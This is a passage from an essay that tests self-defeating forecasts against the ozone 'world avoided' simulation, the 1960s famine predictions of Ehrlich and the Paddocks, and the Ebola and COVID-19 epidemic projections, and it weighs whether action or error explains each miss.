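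The Antarctic hole is the best evidence because it shows how the real atmosphere responds when high chlorine and extreme cold coincide. It serves the same purpose here as the tests in which engineers set a computer's clock forward to 2000. The later results are less certain because they apply this chemistry to conditions that nobody has observed. The figure for 2020 depends on chlorine rising to two to three times its actual peak, and the figure for 2065 depends on it rising much higher still.

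The team lists several simplifications. The model takes its ocean temperatures from simulations that leave out the extra warming from CFCs, which are strong greenhouse gases (so the Protocol also affected how a well-known 1988 climate projection turned out). The model also lacks detailed chemistry for the lower atmosphere. Faster circulation in the stratosphere would destroy CFCs sooner than the scenario assumes, so the simulation may overstate how much would have built up.

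The assumption of steady growth is much more doubtful. The two models agree about the ozone partly because both used the same emissions, so their agreement is not evidence that the emissions are realistic. Emissions depend on how many refrigerators and spray cans people would have bought by 2065, which cannot be predicted from chemistry. Growth of 3% a year is low compared with the 12% to 17% of the years before 1974, but few products keep growing for ninety years. At 1% a year, production in 2065 would have been about two and a half times its 1974 level instead of fifteen times. Newman and colleagues accept that nobody can predict how high concentrations would have gone, and suggest treating the simulation as a range of chlorine levels from which to choose. Ozone in the simulation falls roughly in proportion to chlorine, so slower growth would have meant a smaller loss at any given date.

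The scenario also assumes that people keep making more CFCs every year, even as a hole opens over the Arctic and sunburn takes five minutes. But the British team found the Antarctic hole with instruments on the ground, and would probably have found it even if Molina and Rowland had never published. Chemists would then have looked for a cause, and governments would probably have acted, though later.

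The simulation is therefore good evidence that unrestricted CFCs would have done enormous damage, but it does not measure how much of that damage the 1974 warning prevented. The warning probably brought action forward by some years. Even a few years could have mattered, because if production had kept growing by at least 12% a year, it would have more than tripled between 1974 and 1984, and much of the extra CFC would still be in the atmosphere. Without the 1974 theory, scientists would also have taken longer to explain the ozone hole once they discovered it.

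### The Arctic hole of 1992

Early in 1992 scientists warned that an ozone hole might soon open over the Northern Hemisphere, but none appeared that winter. In a newspaper column, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1992) described how people who doubted that environmental problems were serious enjoyed the mistake. The columnist George Will cited a "lengthening list of traumas to the planet" that were supposed to have happened but had not.

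The warning influenced policy. In February, President George H. W. Bush brought forward the phase-out of American CFC production to the end of 1995. But this could not have prevented an ozone hole that winter, because the chlorine in the stratosphere came from emissions years earlier. Even a complete worldwide ban on the day of the warning would have made no difference by spring.

The reason was a winter much warmer than normal. Meadows explains that chlorine over the north had reached the highest level ever measured, so scientists had good grounds for expecting a large loss when sunlight returned. But the ice crystals that make chlorine so destructive did not form in the warmer air. Weather strongly affects ozone in any single year. In *Stratospheric Ozone*, Steinbrecht, Weber and colleagues (2026) identify the movement of air in the lower stratosphere as the main source of variation over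 periods shorter than a year.

The 1992 warning was therefore not a self-defeating forecast, although people acted on it. Whether it was a mistake depends on how confidently each person made it. Someone who said that a hole would form if the cold lasted may well have been right, but saying simply that a hole was coming meant claiming to know the weather weeks ahead. Will's side also made a mistake if they took a warm winter as evidence that chlorine was harmless. As Meadows pointed out that June, the chlorine was still there, and a hole might or might not open the following year.

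Over several decades, policy explains the absence of a regular Arctic ozone hole better than weather does. A warm winter can prevent a hole that year, but the Arctic has had many cold winters since 1992. In the "world avoided" simulation, a deep hole was established over the Arctic by 2020. In reality, chlorine had been falling for about twenty years by then, and although cold winters still cause serious ozone losses in the north, no such hole forms regularly.

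### The ozone layer in 2026

Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty. The atmosphere is recovering more slowly because the chemicals already released last so long. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of these chemicals over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to levels before the hole.

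The size of the hole in a single year is a poor measure of this recovery. In its September 2026 bulletin, WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The ozone deficit peaked at about 37 million tons, compared with an average of 50 million for 1990 to 2010. The next hole was the largest in a decade (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). The Ozone Secretariat ranks it seventh largest by area since 1979 and attributes its size mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex. Chlorine levels can hardly have changed much in twelve months, so the difference between the two years was mostly due to weather.

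Weather also affects the area of the ozone hole, so scientists need more than area to isolate the effect of the phase-out. In *Nature* in 2025, Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues worked out at which altitudes and in which months ozone should recover first if falling chlorine was responsible, then compared this pattern with satellite measurements from 2005 onwards. By 2018 the match was strong enough to rule out natural variation with 95% confidence. According to NASA (2025), the 2025 hole would have been over a million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 25 years earlier.

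In *The hole in the ozone layer is healing* (Kovac, 2026), Suzanne Paulson, an atmospheric chemist at the University of California, Los Angeles, says that the ozone layer has recovered more slowly than scientists predicted and has shown no major improvement in recent years.

WMO and the UN Environment Programme publish a full scientific assessment every four years. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the executive summary of the latest assessment and gives the end of 2026 as the release date for the full report. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates are conditional forecasts too, since they depend on current policies remaining in place.

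They may also be too early, because the treaty allows factories to use ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other chemicals. Negotiators believed that only about 0.5% of this material would escape and that its use would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that both assumptions were wrong. According to Down To Earth's summary, *Repair delayed* (2026), feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now escapes. At current rates, this could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11), to about 2073. The delay is counted from about 2066 rather than the assessment's date of 2040, so the study must be using a different measure of recovery.

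Governments can still make this forecast fail by controlling the leaks. They need to know where the emissions come from, but large parts of the world have few monitoring stations. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed building more, especially in the Global South, but could not agree on how host countries would operate them. Monitoring has led to action before. In 2018 measurements revealed an unexplained rise in emissions of a banned CFC, which researchers traced largely to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

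## Famine warnings from Malthus to the 1970s

In the late 1960s several American writers predicted that huge famines would strike poor countries within about ten years. Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people, whereas the best-known forecast was for hundreds of millions of deaths. The argument behind these forecasts goes back to the English clergyman and economist Thomas Robert Malthus. He made a different kind of claim, though people often remember him as having predicted a famine too.

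### What Malthus claimed

Malthus, in *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, published in 1798, compared how fast population and food can grow. In the United States, where good land was plentiful, the population had doubled every 25 years, and he took this as the rate when nothing holds people back. He assumed that farmers could at best add, every 25 years, as much food as they produced at the start. He thought even this was far too generous. In symbols, with P and F as the starting amounts and t in years:

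Population = P × 2^(t/25)

Food = F × (1 + t/25)

Malthus applied this to Britain, which he took to have seven million people and just enough food for them.

| Years from the start | People, if nothing checks growth | People the food could support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 million | 7 million |
| 25 | 14 million | 14 million |
| 50 | 28 million | 21 million |
| 75 | 56 million | 28 million |
| 100 | 112 million | 35 million |

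People cannot live without food, so the population in the middle column can never exist, and some check must hold the numbers down. In the 1807 edition of the *Essay on Population*, Malthus divided these checks into two kinds. Preventive checks reduce births, mainly because people who fear they couldn't support a family marry late or not at all. Positive checks, such as disease and war, shorten lives. He thought lack of food was the ultimate check, but "never the immediate check, except in cases of actual famine".

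This law is conditional, and Malthus said its condition had never fully held, because some people in every known society delayed marriage. He gave no date for a famine, but he claimed that if births ran well ahead of the food supply, deaths would soon exceed births unless people emigrated. "Though we cannot always predict the mode," he wrote, "we may with certainty predict the fact."

Malthus was arguing against William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, who believed that society could be perfected. He claimed that no reform could lift the pressure of population "even for a single century". He was not issuing a warning, since he did not think anyone could remove the danger. This part of his argument was unconditional, and it now looks wrong, because most people in the richest countries have had enough to eat for about a century while populations have grown.

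Malthus's estimate of food growth was more accurate than his reputation suggests. He calculated that in 225 years an unchecked population would grow 512-fold and food tenfold. By 2023, when the 225 years ended, the world had about eight billion people, roughly eight times as many as in his day. Food must have grown at least as much, so tenfold was a reasonable guess for the total, although most of the growth came after 1960 and was much faster than his rule allowed. Population, however, had doubled about three times instead of nine. Malthus believed that population always increases where there is food for it, but birth rates have fallen furthest in countries where food is plentiful.

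### The forecasts of 1967 and 1968

The twentieth-century forecasts, which specified dates, followed two terrible harvests in India, where the monsoon failed in 1965 and 1966. In *The Population Bomb*, the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich (1968) reported that world population rose by some 70 million in 1966 without a matching rise in food production. That year the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop, nine million tons, to India.

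In 1967 the brothers William and Paul Paddock, an agronomist and a retired diplomat, published *Famine 1975!* They argued that from 1975 the United States would no longer have enough spare grain for every country that needed it. They therefore proposed sorting countries by triage, as army doctors do when they have too many casualties and treat only those whom treatment can save. *Threat of Famine*, a 1968 review of the book, lists the countries in each group. The Paddocks would have abandoned India, Egypt and Haiti as hopeless. They thought Libya and Gambia would manage without help, and wanted to send the food to countries such as Pakistan and Tunisia.

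Ehrlich thought there was "no rational choice" except some form of this plan. He had already forecast, in a 1967 article for *New Scientist*, that the famines would come between 1970 and 1985, according to the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026). His book, written with his wife Anne, came out in May 1968 and eventually sold three million copies.

Ehrlich's main example was India. He quoted Raymond Ewell, who did not see how the country could feed another 200 million people by 1980, and Louis Bean, who thought Indian grain production had reached its maximum for the time being. Bean put the odds at two to one that the harvest would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years. An Indian diplomat hoped his country would be self-sufficient by 1971. Ehrlich called this a fantasy and said he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who believed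 it.

### A forecast that no action could excuse

The prologue of *The Population Bomb* opens by stating that the battle to feed humanity is over. Ehrlich then predicts that hundreds of millions of people will starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing can prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate.

These words rule out the usual excuse for a failed warning, that people acted on it. Ehrlich put the probability of famine close to 1 whether or not they did. Suppose he meant 95% in each case. The agronomist's formula for combining the two possibilities then gives

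P(famine) = 0.95 × P(crash programmes) + 0.95 × P(no crash programmes) = 0.95

whatever the chance that governments respond. If the famine doesn't come, the forecast has failed, and it makes no difference whether the world did nothing or made an enormous effort because of the book. Even proof that Ehrlich had personally inspired the rescue would show that he was wrong to think rescue impossible.

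Other passages are more careful. Just after the sentence about the death rate, Ehrlich says programmes to grow more food could save many lives, so he thought action could affect the size of the disaster. In the first chapter he admits the scale is hard to guess. If the optimists were right, he says, the existing level of misery would last perhaps two more decades. If the pessimists were right, massive famines would come "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's". He thought most of the evidence favoured the pessimists and recommended planning as if they were correct.

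That is a reasonable way to argue under uncertainty, and quoting only the prologue makes the book sound more certain than it is. But Ehrlich chose to open with the certain version. He also put the chance that Americans would adopt the measures he wanted at perhaps one in a thousand, and hoped his readers could raise it to one in a hundred. A reader who worked out his unconditional forecast from the rest of the book would therefore still have expected a catastrophe.

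Ehrlich plainly wanted to move people, which may explain why he stated his warning as a certainty. But he still claimed that nothing would work, and his motive doesn't justify reading that as a claim that some remedy would.

### What happened

Parts of the forecast looked plausible for several years. Bad harvests in 1972 helped triple the price of wheat by 1974. In the mid-1970s, Time described famine as rampant in Ethiopia and across the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, and said one poor harvest could bring massive hunger to India. In Time's *What to Do*, the plant breeder Norman Borlaug, whose work had greatly raised wheat yields, said that it would take "a tremendous disaster from famine" before people faced the population problem, and that the conditions for one were in place.

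Even on the higher estimates, famines in the 1970s killed a few million people, far fewer than the predicted "hundreds of millions", which would mean at least 200 million. Estimates of deaths in Bangladesh in 1974 range from an official 26,000 to about 1.5 million. Famine killed perhaps 100,000 people in the Sahel and up to 200,000 in Ethiopia. After 1975, hunger killed a great many Cambodians under the Khmer Rouge, largely because of the regime's policies.

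*The battle to feed humanity is over* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2026) cites Our World in Data figures showing that large famines killed 29.7 million people in the 1960s and 1.1 million in the 2010s, a fall of about 99% after adjusting for population growth. This is a real achievement but a poor test of Ehrlich's predictions, because most of the 1960s deaths came from the Chinese famine at the start of the decade. That famine ended years before he wrote and had much more to do with government policy than with population.

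Counting deaths from long-term malnutrition as well as famine does not make Ehrlich's forecast correct, because his starting point already included them. The wider count is far larger, since hunger weakens children and they die of ordinary infections. Ehrlich cited an estimate that at least 3.5 million people would starve in 1968, which comes to 35 million over ten years with no worsening, and he called this "a mere handful" compared with what was coming. He was predicting a steep rise in deaths, but the world death rate was lower at the end of the 1970s than at the beginning.

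The forecasts about India failed more gradually. The harvest stayed within Bean's range for one year, then rose above it, to about 99 million tons in 1969–70 and 108 million in 1970–71. Bean had allowed for being wrong by offering only two-to-one odds. Grain imports fell from about 10 million tons in 1966 to about 2 million in 1971, close to the self-sufficiency that Ehrlich had called a fantasy. Imports rose again after a drought but were very small by 1977. India added about 180 million people between 1967 and 1980 and had no famine of the kind Ewell feared, although tens of millions of Indians still ate too little.

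Grain yields per hectare have roughly tripled worldwide since the early 1960s. Births have fallen from about 5.3 children per woman in 1963 to about 2.2, according to *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children* (James, 2026). The fall in births cannot explain why the famines predicted for the 1970s did not happen, because having fewer babies hardly reduces the demand for food within a few years. Ehrlich himself wrote that even drastic population control would need decades to work. The explanation must therefore lie in the food supply.

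### Whether the warnings caused the rescue

Most of the extra food came from the Green Revolution, the spread of new varieties of wheat and rice together with fertiliser and irrigation. Traditional wheat grows tall, and with a lot of fertiliser the ear becomes too heavy for the stalk and the plant falls over before harvest. Borlaug crossed Mexican wheats with a short Japanese type to produce plants with short, stiff stalks. These could carry much more grain, so extra fertiliser increased the harvest. Breeders in the Philippines did the same for rice.

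The dates show how much of this work came before the two famous books.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1943 | The Rockefeller Foundation starts a crop programme in Mexico, which Borlaug joins a year later |
| 1959 | A team sponsored by the Ford Foundation warns of a grain shortage in India |
| 1960 | The Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines |
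| 1962 | Mexico releases its first short-stemmed wheats |
| 1965 | India imports its first few hundred tons of the new wheat seed |
| 1966 | India imports 18,000 tons of seed, and the rice institute releases its high-yielding variety IR8 |
| 1967 | The Paddocks publish *Famine 1975!* |
| 1968 | Ehrlich publishes *The Population Bomb*, and India harvests about a third more wheat than ever before |

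The books therefore cannot have caused the breeding programmes or India's decision to buy the seed. Even the term "Green Revolution" is slightly older than *The Population Bomb*. William Gaud, who headed the American aid agency, coined it in a speech on 8 March 1968, two days before the *Washington Post* reprinted Ehrlich's article, which said the battle to feed humanity was over.

Earlier warnings are more likely to have helped prevent the famines they predicted. Desrochers, a geographer, points out that Ehrlich's book followed many other books, reports and pamphlets about overpopulation. American foundations had paid for crop research partly out of fear of hunger.

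The Ford Foundation report of 1959 is the clearest case. The team estimated that India would need 110 million tons of grain by 1965–66 and would fall 28 million tons short if production grew no faster than before. They recommended concentrating fertiliser, good seed and credit in the districts where they would help most, and India began trying this in selected districts in 1960. Ehrlich is probably referring to the team's forecast when he complains that India blamed its troubles on the weather and forgot that its government had predicted them.

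The forecast was fairly accurate. In 1964–65, a good year, India harvested about 89 million tons, 21 million below the target. Drought then cut the next harvest to 72 million. The report did not prevent the shortage it described, partly because the drought was so severe and partly because India lacked crop varieties that could make full use of fertiliser. But officials and farmers in the selected districts had several years' practice in intensive farming by the time the new seed arrived.

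The shortage probably did more than any forecast. Two failed harvests made the Indian government willing to risk planting foreign seed, and President Lyndon Johnson added pressure by approving grain shipments only a little at a time until India spent more on agriculture. Historians disagree about how much his pressure mattered, since India's agriculture minister, Chidambaram Subramaniam, already wanted most of the same reforms. Once farmers saw their neighbours' harvests, they adopted the foreign varieties for the profit.

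The rescue also depended on American grain. Nine million tons was enough to feed roughly 50 to 60 million people for a year at Indian consumption levels of the time. Without it, a very large famine could well have occurred in 1966 and 1967. The United States had been sending surplus food abroad under a 1954 law, so the aid was not prompted by the Paddocks, who advised ending food shipments to India.

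The books may have had more effect on population policy. The Conversation's *A long fuse* describes how politicians of both American parties called for lower birth rates around this time and President Richard Nixon approved a national commission on population growth. Ehrlich became the best-known advocate for this cause. The books may also have made it easier to raise money for crop research in the 1970s, but by then millions of farmers were already planting the varieties.

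### The world without the new varieties

In *Science* in 2003, the economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin used a model of world food markets to estimate what would have happened if developing countries had had only the crop varieties of 1965. In their model, those countries' crop yields would have been about 20% to 24% lower by 2000, and food prices 35% to 66% higher. People there would have eaten 13% to 14% fewer calories on average, and another 32 to 42 million young children would have been malnourished.

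In the model, calories fall by less than yields because people respond to scarcity. High prices lead farmers to plant more land and countries to import more. Ehrlich made little allowance for such adjustments.

Some countries have soils and climates that suit the crops breeders improved first, while others had to wait for later varieties. In *Two Blades of Grass* (2021), Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Mose Wingender compared how these countries developed as improved varieties of each crop became available. They estimated that the new varieties raised yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010. They also estimated that if the Green Revolution had come ten years later, the developing world's income per person in 2010 would have been 17% lower and its population 223 million larger.

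The population would have been larger with less food because better harvests reduced births even more than they reduced deaths. This is surprising, since one would expect less food to mean fewer people, as Malthus would have predicted.

Neither study implies famine on the scale that Ehrlich predicted. A 13% fall in average calories would have killed many people who were already close to starvation, and tens of millions more malnourished children would have been a disaster, but far fewer than hundreds of millions of people would have died. The estimates are also for 2000 and 2010, after decades of breeding. In the 1970s, the decade Ehrlich was writing about, the new varieties covered only a minority of the land in poor countries, so removing them would have made less difference. These figures also don't support the popular claim that Borlaug saved a billion lives.

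Both studies describe gradual change better than sudden shortage. In market models, grain goes to whoever can pay, and governments let it move. In 1974 a country with 15% less grain might have had panic buying and export bans, and the poorest people could have starved even though the average person had enough. The studies therefore probably understate the risk of famine in a bad year. Reaching Ehrlich's number, though, would have required such failures across most of Asia at once, and the failure of foreign aid too.

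Two things best explain why the predicted disaster did not happen. India faced a serious danger of famine in the mid-1960s, and people already working on the problem prevented the worst. The much larger famine that Ehrlich considered unavoidable would probably never have happened anyway.

### Ehrlich's defence and his critics

In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) maintained that the basic message of *The Population Bomb* was even more important than forty years earlier. They regretted including imagined scenarios of the future, because critics had treated these as predictions even though they had said in the book that they were not. The complaint is fair for the scenarios, but the sentence about hundreds of millions of deaths is in the prologue, and Ehrlich stated it as fact.

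Their main explanation was that agriculture had done better than anyone could have expected. In Publishers Weekly's *PW Talks with Paul and Anne Ehrlich*, Paul Ehrlich said that the Green Revolution had been more successful than they had expected and had made more food available. Population Connection, a campaign group he helped to found, goes further and calls the rise in yields unforeseeable. It also reports his argument that the warnings of 1968 were meant to prevent horrific outcomes.

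The rise in yields was hard to predict, but the new varieties were already known. *The Population Bomb* mentions them as a hopeful sign and adds that nobody could yet judge their potential. That was true in 1968 and was a good reason to be uncertain about the 1970s, but Ehrlich used it only to dismiss the optimists.

Ehrlich wrote that no programme could prevent the disaster, so the second argument, that he meant to prevent it, does not defend his forecast. It would be a good defence if he had written that hundreds of millions would starve unless farmers doubled their yields, because the harvests that followed would then have left the forecast untested.

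Critics sometimes overstate their case as well. In 2009 the economist Peter Klein, in *Department of They Just Don't Get It*, replied to the Ehrlichs that none of the main predictions in *The Population Bomb*, including rapid population growth, had come true. But Ehrlich gave a doubling time of about 37 years, and world population doubled in 43, from 3.5 billion in 1968 to 7 billion in 2011. His population forecast was nearly right, though he was badly wrong about whether the world could feed that many people.

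Another defence of Ehrlich is that he was only early. According to the Genetic Literacy Project, the *New York Times* used the word "premature" in its obituary after he died in March 2026. Ehrlich's 1971 revised edition had already added the 1980s to a forecast originally made for the 1970s. In 1976 the Paddocks' publisher reissued *Famine 1975!* as *Time of Famines*, with no year in the title. A forecaster may revise a date when new evidence comes in, but the original date still counts as a miss. Moving the date also gets harder to justify as birth rates fall. Moss (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful*, points out that countries including China, Japan and South Korea are now trying to persuade people to have more children.

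The harm in that title is what people did, or might have done, because they believed the forecast. Ehrlich thought it would not matter much if he was wrong. He compared his position to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God because a believer loses little if God does not exist. He wrote that if he was right, his measures would save the world, and if he was wrong, people would still be better fed, better housed and happier.

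Some of the measures Paul Ehrlich supported were harmful. He argued that the United States should have pressed India to sterilise all men with three or more children, and called this "coercion in a good cause". *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026) recounts that the Indian government sterilised more than eight million people in 1976 and 1977. Officials sometimes made ration cards conditional on the operation. *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (Dorling, 2026) says that Ehrlich's emphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies. How much he influenced India is uncertain, because an Indian politician had first proposed the sterilisation policy he supported.

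Triage could have done even more damage. The Paddocks wanted to stop sending food to India because they thought the country was beyond saving. If the American government had taken that advice during the drought, millions of Indians might have starved, and their deaths would have seemed to prove the Paddocks right. A forecast that nothing will help can become self-fulfilling if people believe it and stop helping. Some experts saw this risk at the time. In 1975, when triage had become popular again, Alan Berg of the World Bank wrote *Fear of Trying* in response.

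People were still arguing about Ehrlich's reputation in December 2026. In November, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had published a tribute that gave *The Population Bomb* a single paragraph and put "failed predictions" in quotation marks. Demsas objected that a scientific journal ought to examine predictions that had so clearly failed. She credited Ehrlich with being specific, because he had named a number and a decade that people could check.

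## Epidemic projections for Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected that Ebola might infect up to 1.4 million people in two West African countries by the following January. In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London projected that COVID-19 could kill 510,000 people in Great Britain. Both projections were conditional on people not responding to the danger, and the actual totals were far lower.

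Human behaviour affects epidemics within weeks, much faster than it affects harvests or the ozone layer. A warning can therefore change the outcome quickly, but so can many other things.

### How a reproduction number becomes a curve

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. If an outbreak starts with 100 cases and R stays constant, the nth round of infection produces 100 × Rⁿ new cases. The table shows the result after ten rounds, which take three to four months for Ebola.

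| R | New cases in the tenth round | Total cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5,767 | 17,100 |
| 1.2 | 619 | 3,215 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 686 |

Reducing R by a fifth, from 1.5 to 1.2, prevents about four-fifths of the cases, because the reduction applies again in every round. Once R is below 1, the outbreak dies out. *Spatial model of Ebola outbreaks contained by behavior change* cites estimates of 1.2 to 2.2 for R at the start of the West African epidemic. Transmission therefore had to fall by 17% to 55% to stop the epidemic from growing.

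The same arithmetic magnifies errors in R. A modeller who assumes that R is 1.5 when it is really 1.2 will overestimate the total fivefold, even if nobody changes their behaviour. A projection that turns out much too high is therefore weak evidence that people responded strongly.

### The CDC's projection for Ebola

Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, used a spreadsheet model and the cases that Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported by late August 2014. Their model divides patients into three groups. On average, a patient in a treatment unit infects 0.12 other people, a patient at home with precautions infects 0.18, and a patient at home without isolation infects 1.8. The precautions include a safe burial, because mourners often touch the body.

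At first about 10% of patients were in treatment units and 8% were at home with precautions, so

R = 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.08 × 0.18 + 0.82 × 1.8 ≈ 1.5

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported Ebola cases by 20 January 2015 if trends continued without additional interventions or changes in community behavior. The CDC estimated that the true number of cases was about 2.5 times the reported number, which raised the projection to 1.4 million.

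They also modelled a response that gradually brought 25% of patients into treatment units and 45% into home or community care with precautions. With that response, R fell to about 0.65 and the epidemic was almost over by the same date. In a similar scenario, starting the response a month later roughly tripled the peak in new daily cases, from 1,335 to 4,178.

The CDC told the public in its *Questions and Answers* that the January figures assumed no additional interventions or changes in community behaviour. Meltzer and colleagues wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" if the planned measures were quickly put in place and kept up. The January figures were therefore a warning rather than an unconditional forecast of how many cases to expect.

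Journalists tended to lead with the projected number of cases. International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014) reported in its headline that the CDC had predicted 1.4 million cases by January, but described this as a worst case in the article. A blogger who followed the epidemic noted in *CDC Statements On MMWR Ebola Estimates* (2014) that the agency's caveats generally appeared much further down the page.

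The epidemic ended with 28,610 reported cases and 11,308 deaths, according to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*. The fair comparison for reported cases is with the projection of 550,000, because the 1.4 million that people often use includes unreported cases. By 20 January Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported about 19,000 cases, so the projection of 550,000 was nearly thirty times too high.

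### Why there were so few cases

The gap opened early in Liberia, as this comparison of projected and reported cases shows.

| Date in 2014 | Projected total | Reported total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | 2,618 | 2,407 |
| 30 September | About 6,000 | About 3,800 |
| 31 October | About 23,000 | 6,525 |

The CDC released its projection on 23 September. A week later it was already more than 50% too high for Liberia. The release cannot have caused this error, because Ebola takes about six days to produce symptoms and health workers then need time to report the case. Late reporting may explain part of the September gap between projected and reported cases, but it cannot explain the much larger gap in October.

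Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, used the CDC's model to estimate how many cases isolation had prevented. They calculated that Liberia would have had 9,097 more cases by the end of October if it had had no treatment units or community care from 23 September. This is a little over half of the gap of about 16,500. The estimate is generous because it compares reality with no isolation at all, while the original projection had assumed some. They also adjusted the shares of patients in isolation until the model matched the reported cases, rather than measuring them, so their estimate includes the effect of anything else that slowed the epidemic.

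The evidence from Lofa County, the first part of Liberia that Ebola reached, is more detailed. Cases there began to fall in late August, before the CDC's projection appeared. *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes* estimates that expanding a treatment centre from 10 beds to 100 reduced infections from the patients it admitted by about two-thirds. But *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County* found that extra beds alone could not explain the decline. When its model included the beds but no change in behaviour, half of the simulations reached at least 13,411 reported cases by 1 November. The model closely matched the real cases once it also included growing awareness of the disease.

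People often changed their behaviour at the same time as outside help arrived. *Decreased Ebola Transmission after Rapid Response to Outbreaks in Remote Areas, Liberia* reports that transmission in nine rural outbreaks fell by 94% after community measures began. Some of these outbreaks might have slowed anyway, but patients in treatment units were far less likely to infect others than patients who died at home.

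Foreign aid helped, though much of it came late. Médecins Sans Frontières ran the centre in Lofa. By contrast, the *New York Times* reported in April 2015 that the eleven treatment units American troops had built in Liberia had treated only 28 Ebola patients. *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* concludes that no single factor explains the outcome, and lists government leadership and communities' own efforts alongside international assistance.

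The models also had errors that no response to the epidemic can explain. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* describes another team's model of the county that contains Monrovia, the capital. The team projected 170,000 cases at worst and 40,000 with much stronger control measures. Even the lower figure, for one county, is more than all three countries reported in the whole epidemic. Most people were still susceptible when the virus stopped spreading, so widespread immunity did not stop it. One possible explanation is that Ebola spread mainly among relatives, carers and mourners. After passing through such a group, it would have reached fewer new people than a model with random contacts predicts.

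Modellers were often too confident as well. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review of published models, found that their uncertainty ranges for R were about 85% narrower when modellers used running totals instead of counts for separate periods, such as weeks. Running totals make the data look smoother than they are because each total includes all the earlier ones and can only rise. The CDC used running totals and judged by eye how well its model fitted them.

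In Liberia, most of the gap between the CDC's projected cases and the actual cases probably came from isolation and changes in behaviour that were already under way, and from the projection's use of August's growth rate for nearly five months. The projection was therefore mostly not self-defeating there. It may have had more influence in Sierra Leone, where the epidemic peaked later, but the American government had announced its main commitment before the projection came out.

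### Imperial College's Report 9

In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) simulated individuals who live in households, go to school or work and meet others nearby. They assumed that R would start at 2.4 and that 0.9% of infected people would die. The model projected that if nobody changed their behaviour, the virus would infect 81% of the population and kill 510,000 people in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. The British figure is close to the 475,000 or so deaths found by multiplying 81% of Britain's 65 million people by 0.9%.

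The report called this scenario unlikely and said that people would probably change their behaviour without being told to. It also modelled two kinds of policy:

- **Mitigation** slows the epidemic without stopping it. Sick people isolate, their households quarantine and people over 70 reduce their contacts. This would halve the deaths, to about 250,000 in Britain and 1.1 to 1.2 million in the United States, but patients would still need at least eight times as many hospital beds as either country could provide.
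- **Suppression** brings R below 1. Everyone reduces their contacts, and schools may close. Governments relax these measures when few patients are in intensive care and bring them back when numbers rise. Over two years this would lead to between 8,700 and 98,000 deaths in Britain, depending on which measures the government used and how early it acted.

The team recommended suppression, and Britain went into lockdown a week later.

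In *COVID-19*, Imperial College London's announcement of the report, Ferguson called the results "concrete estimates of the scale of the threat countries now face". This wording may have made the 510,000 figure easier to read as a plain prediction, and many people later repeated it as one. Boudry described at the time how some then treated Ferguson's lower estimate under lockdown as an admission of error.

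*What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, a critical review, argues that modellers typically projected what would happen without a policy but not with it, so their projections could not be tested once governments adopted the policy. This is true of the projection of 510,000 deaths, but Report 9 also projected the results of suppression, and those projections were too low. By March 2022, about 190,000 people in the United Kingdom had died with COVID-19 on their death certificates. The comparison is rough because the real restrictions differed from those in the model, and new variants and vaccines arrived.

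Later runs of the model suggest one reason. Ken Rice and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh reported in the *BMJ* in 2020 that it would have forecast Britain's first wave well with a starting R of about 3.5. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides the files needed to reproduce the report's results. CODECHECK, a scheme in which an outsider runs a study's code, issued a certificate for these files. The certificate confirms that the program produces the published numbers, but not that its assumptions are right.

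If a reproduction number of 2.4 was too low, Report 9 did not exaggerate how fast the virus would spread if people did not change their behavior. Antibody surveys after the first wave also found death rates among infected people broadly in line with the assumed 0.9%. In the United States, deaths passed one million in May 2022 despite restrictions and vaccines, so the projection of 2.2 million deaths without any response is plausible.

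Without a lockdown, many people in Britain would still have stayed at home once hospitals began to fill. The projection of 510,000 deaths is therefore the wrong baseline for estimating how many lives the lockdown saved, and it does not show that the lockdown saved hundreds of thousands. It may be a reasonable baseline for estimating the combined effect of everything people did.

### Sweden and the dispute over deaths averted

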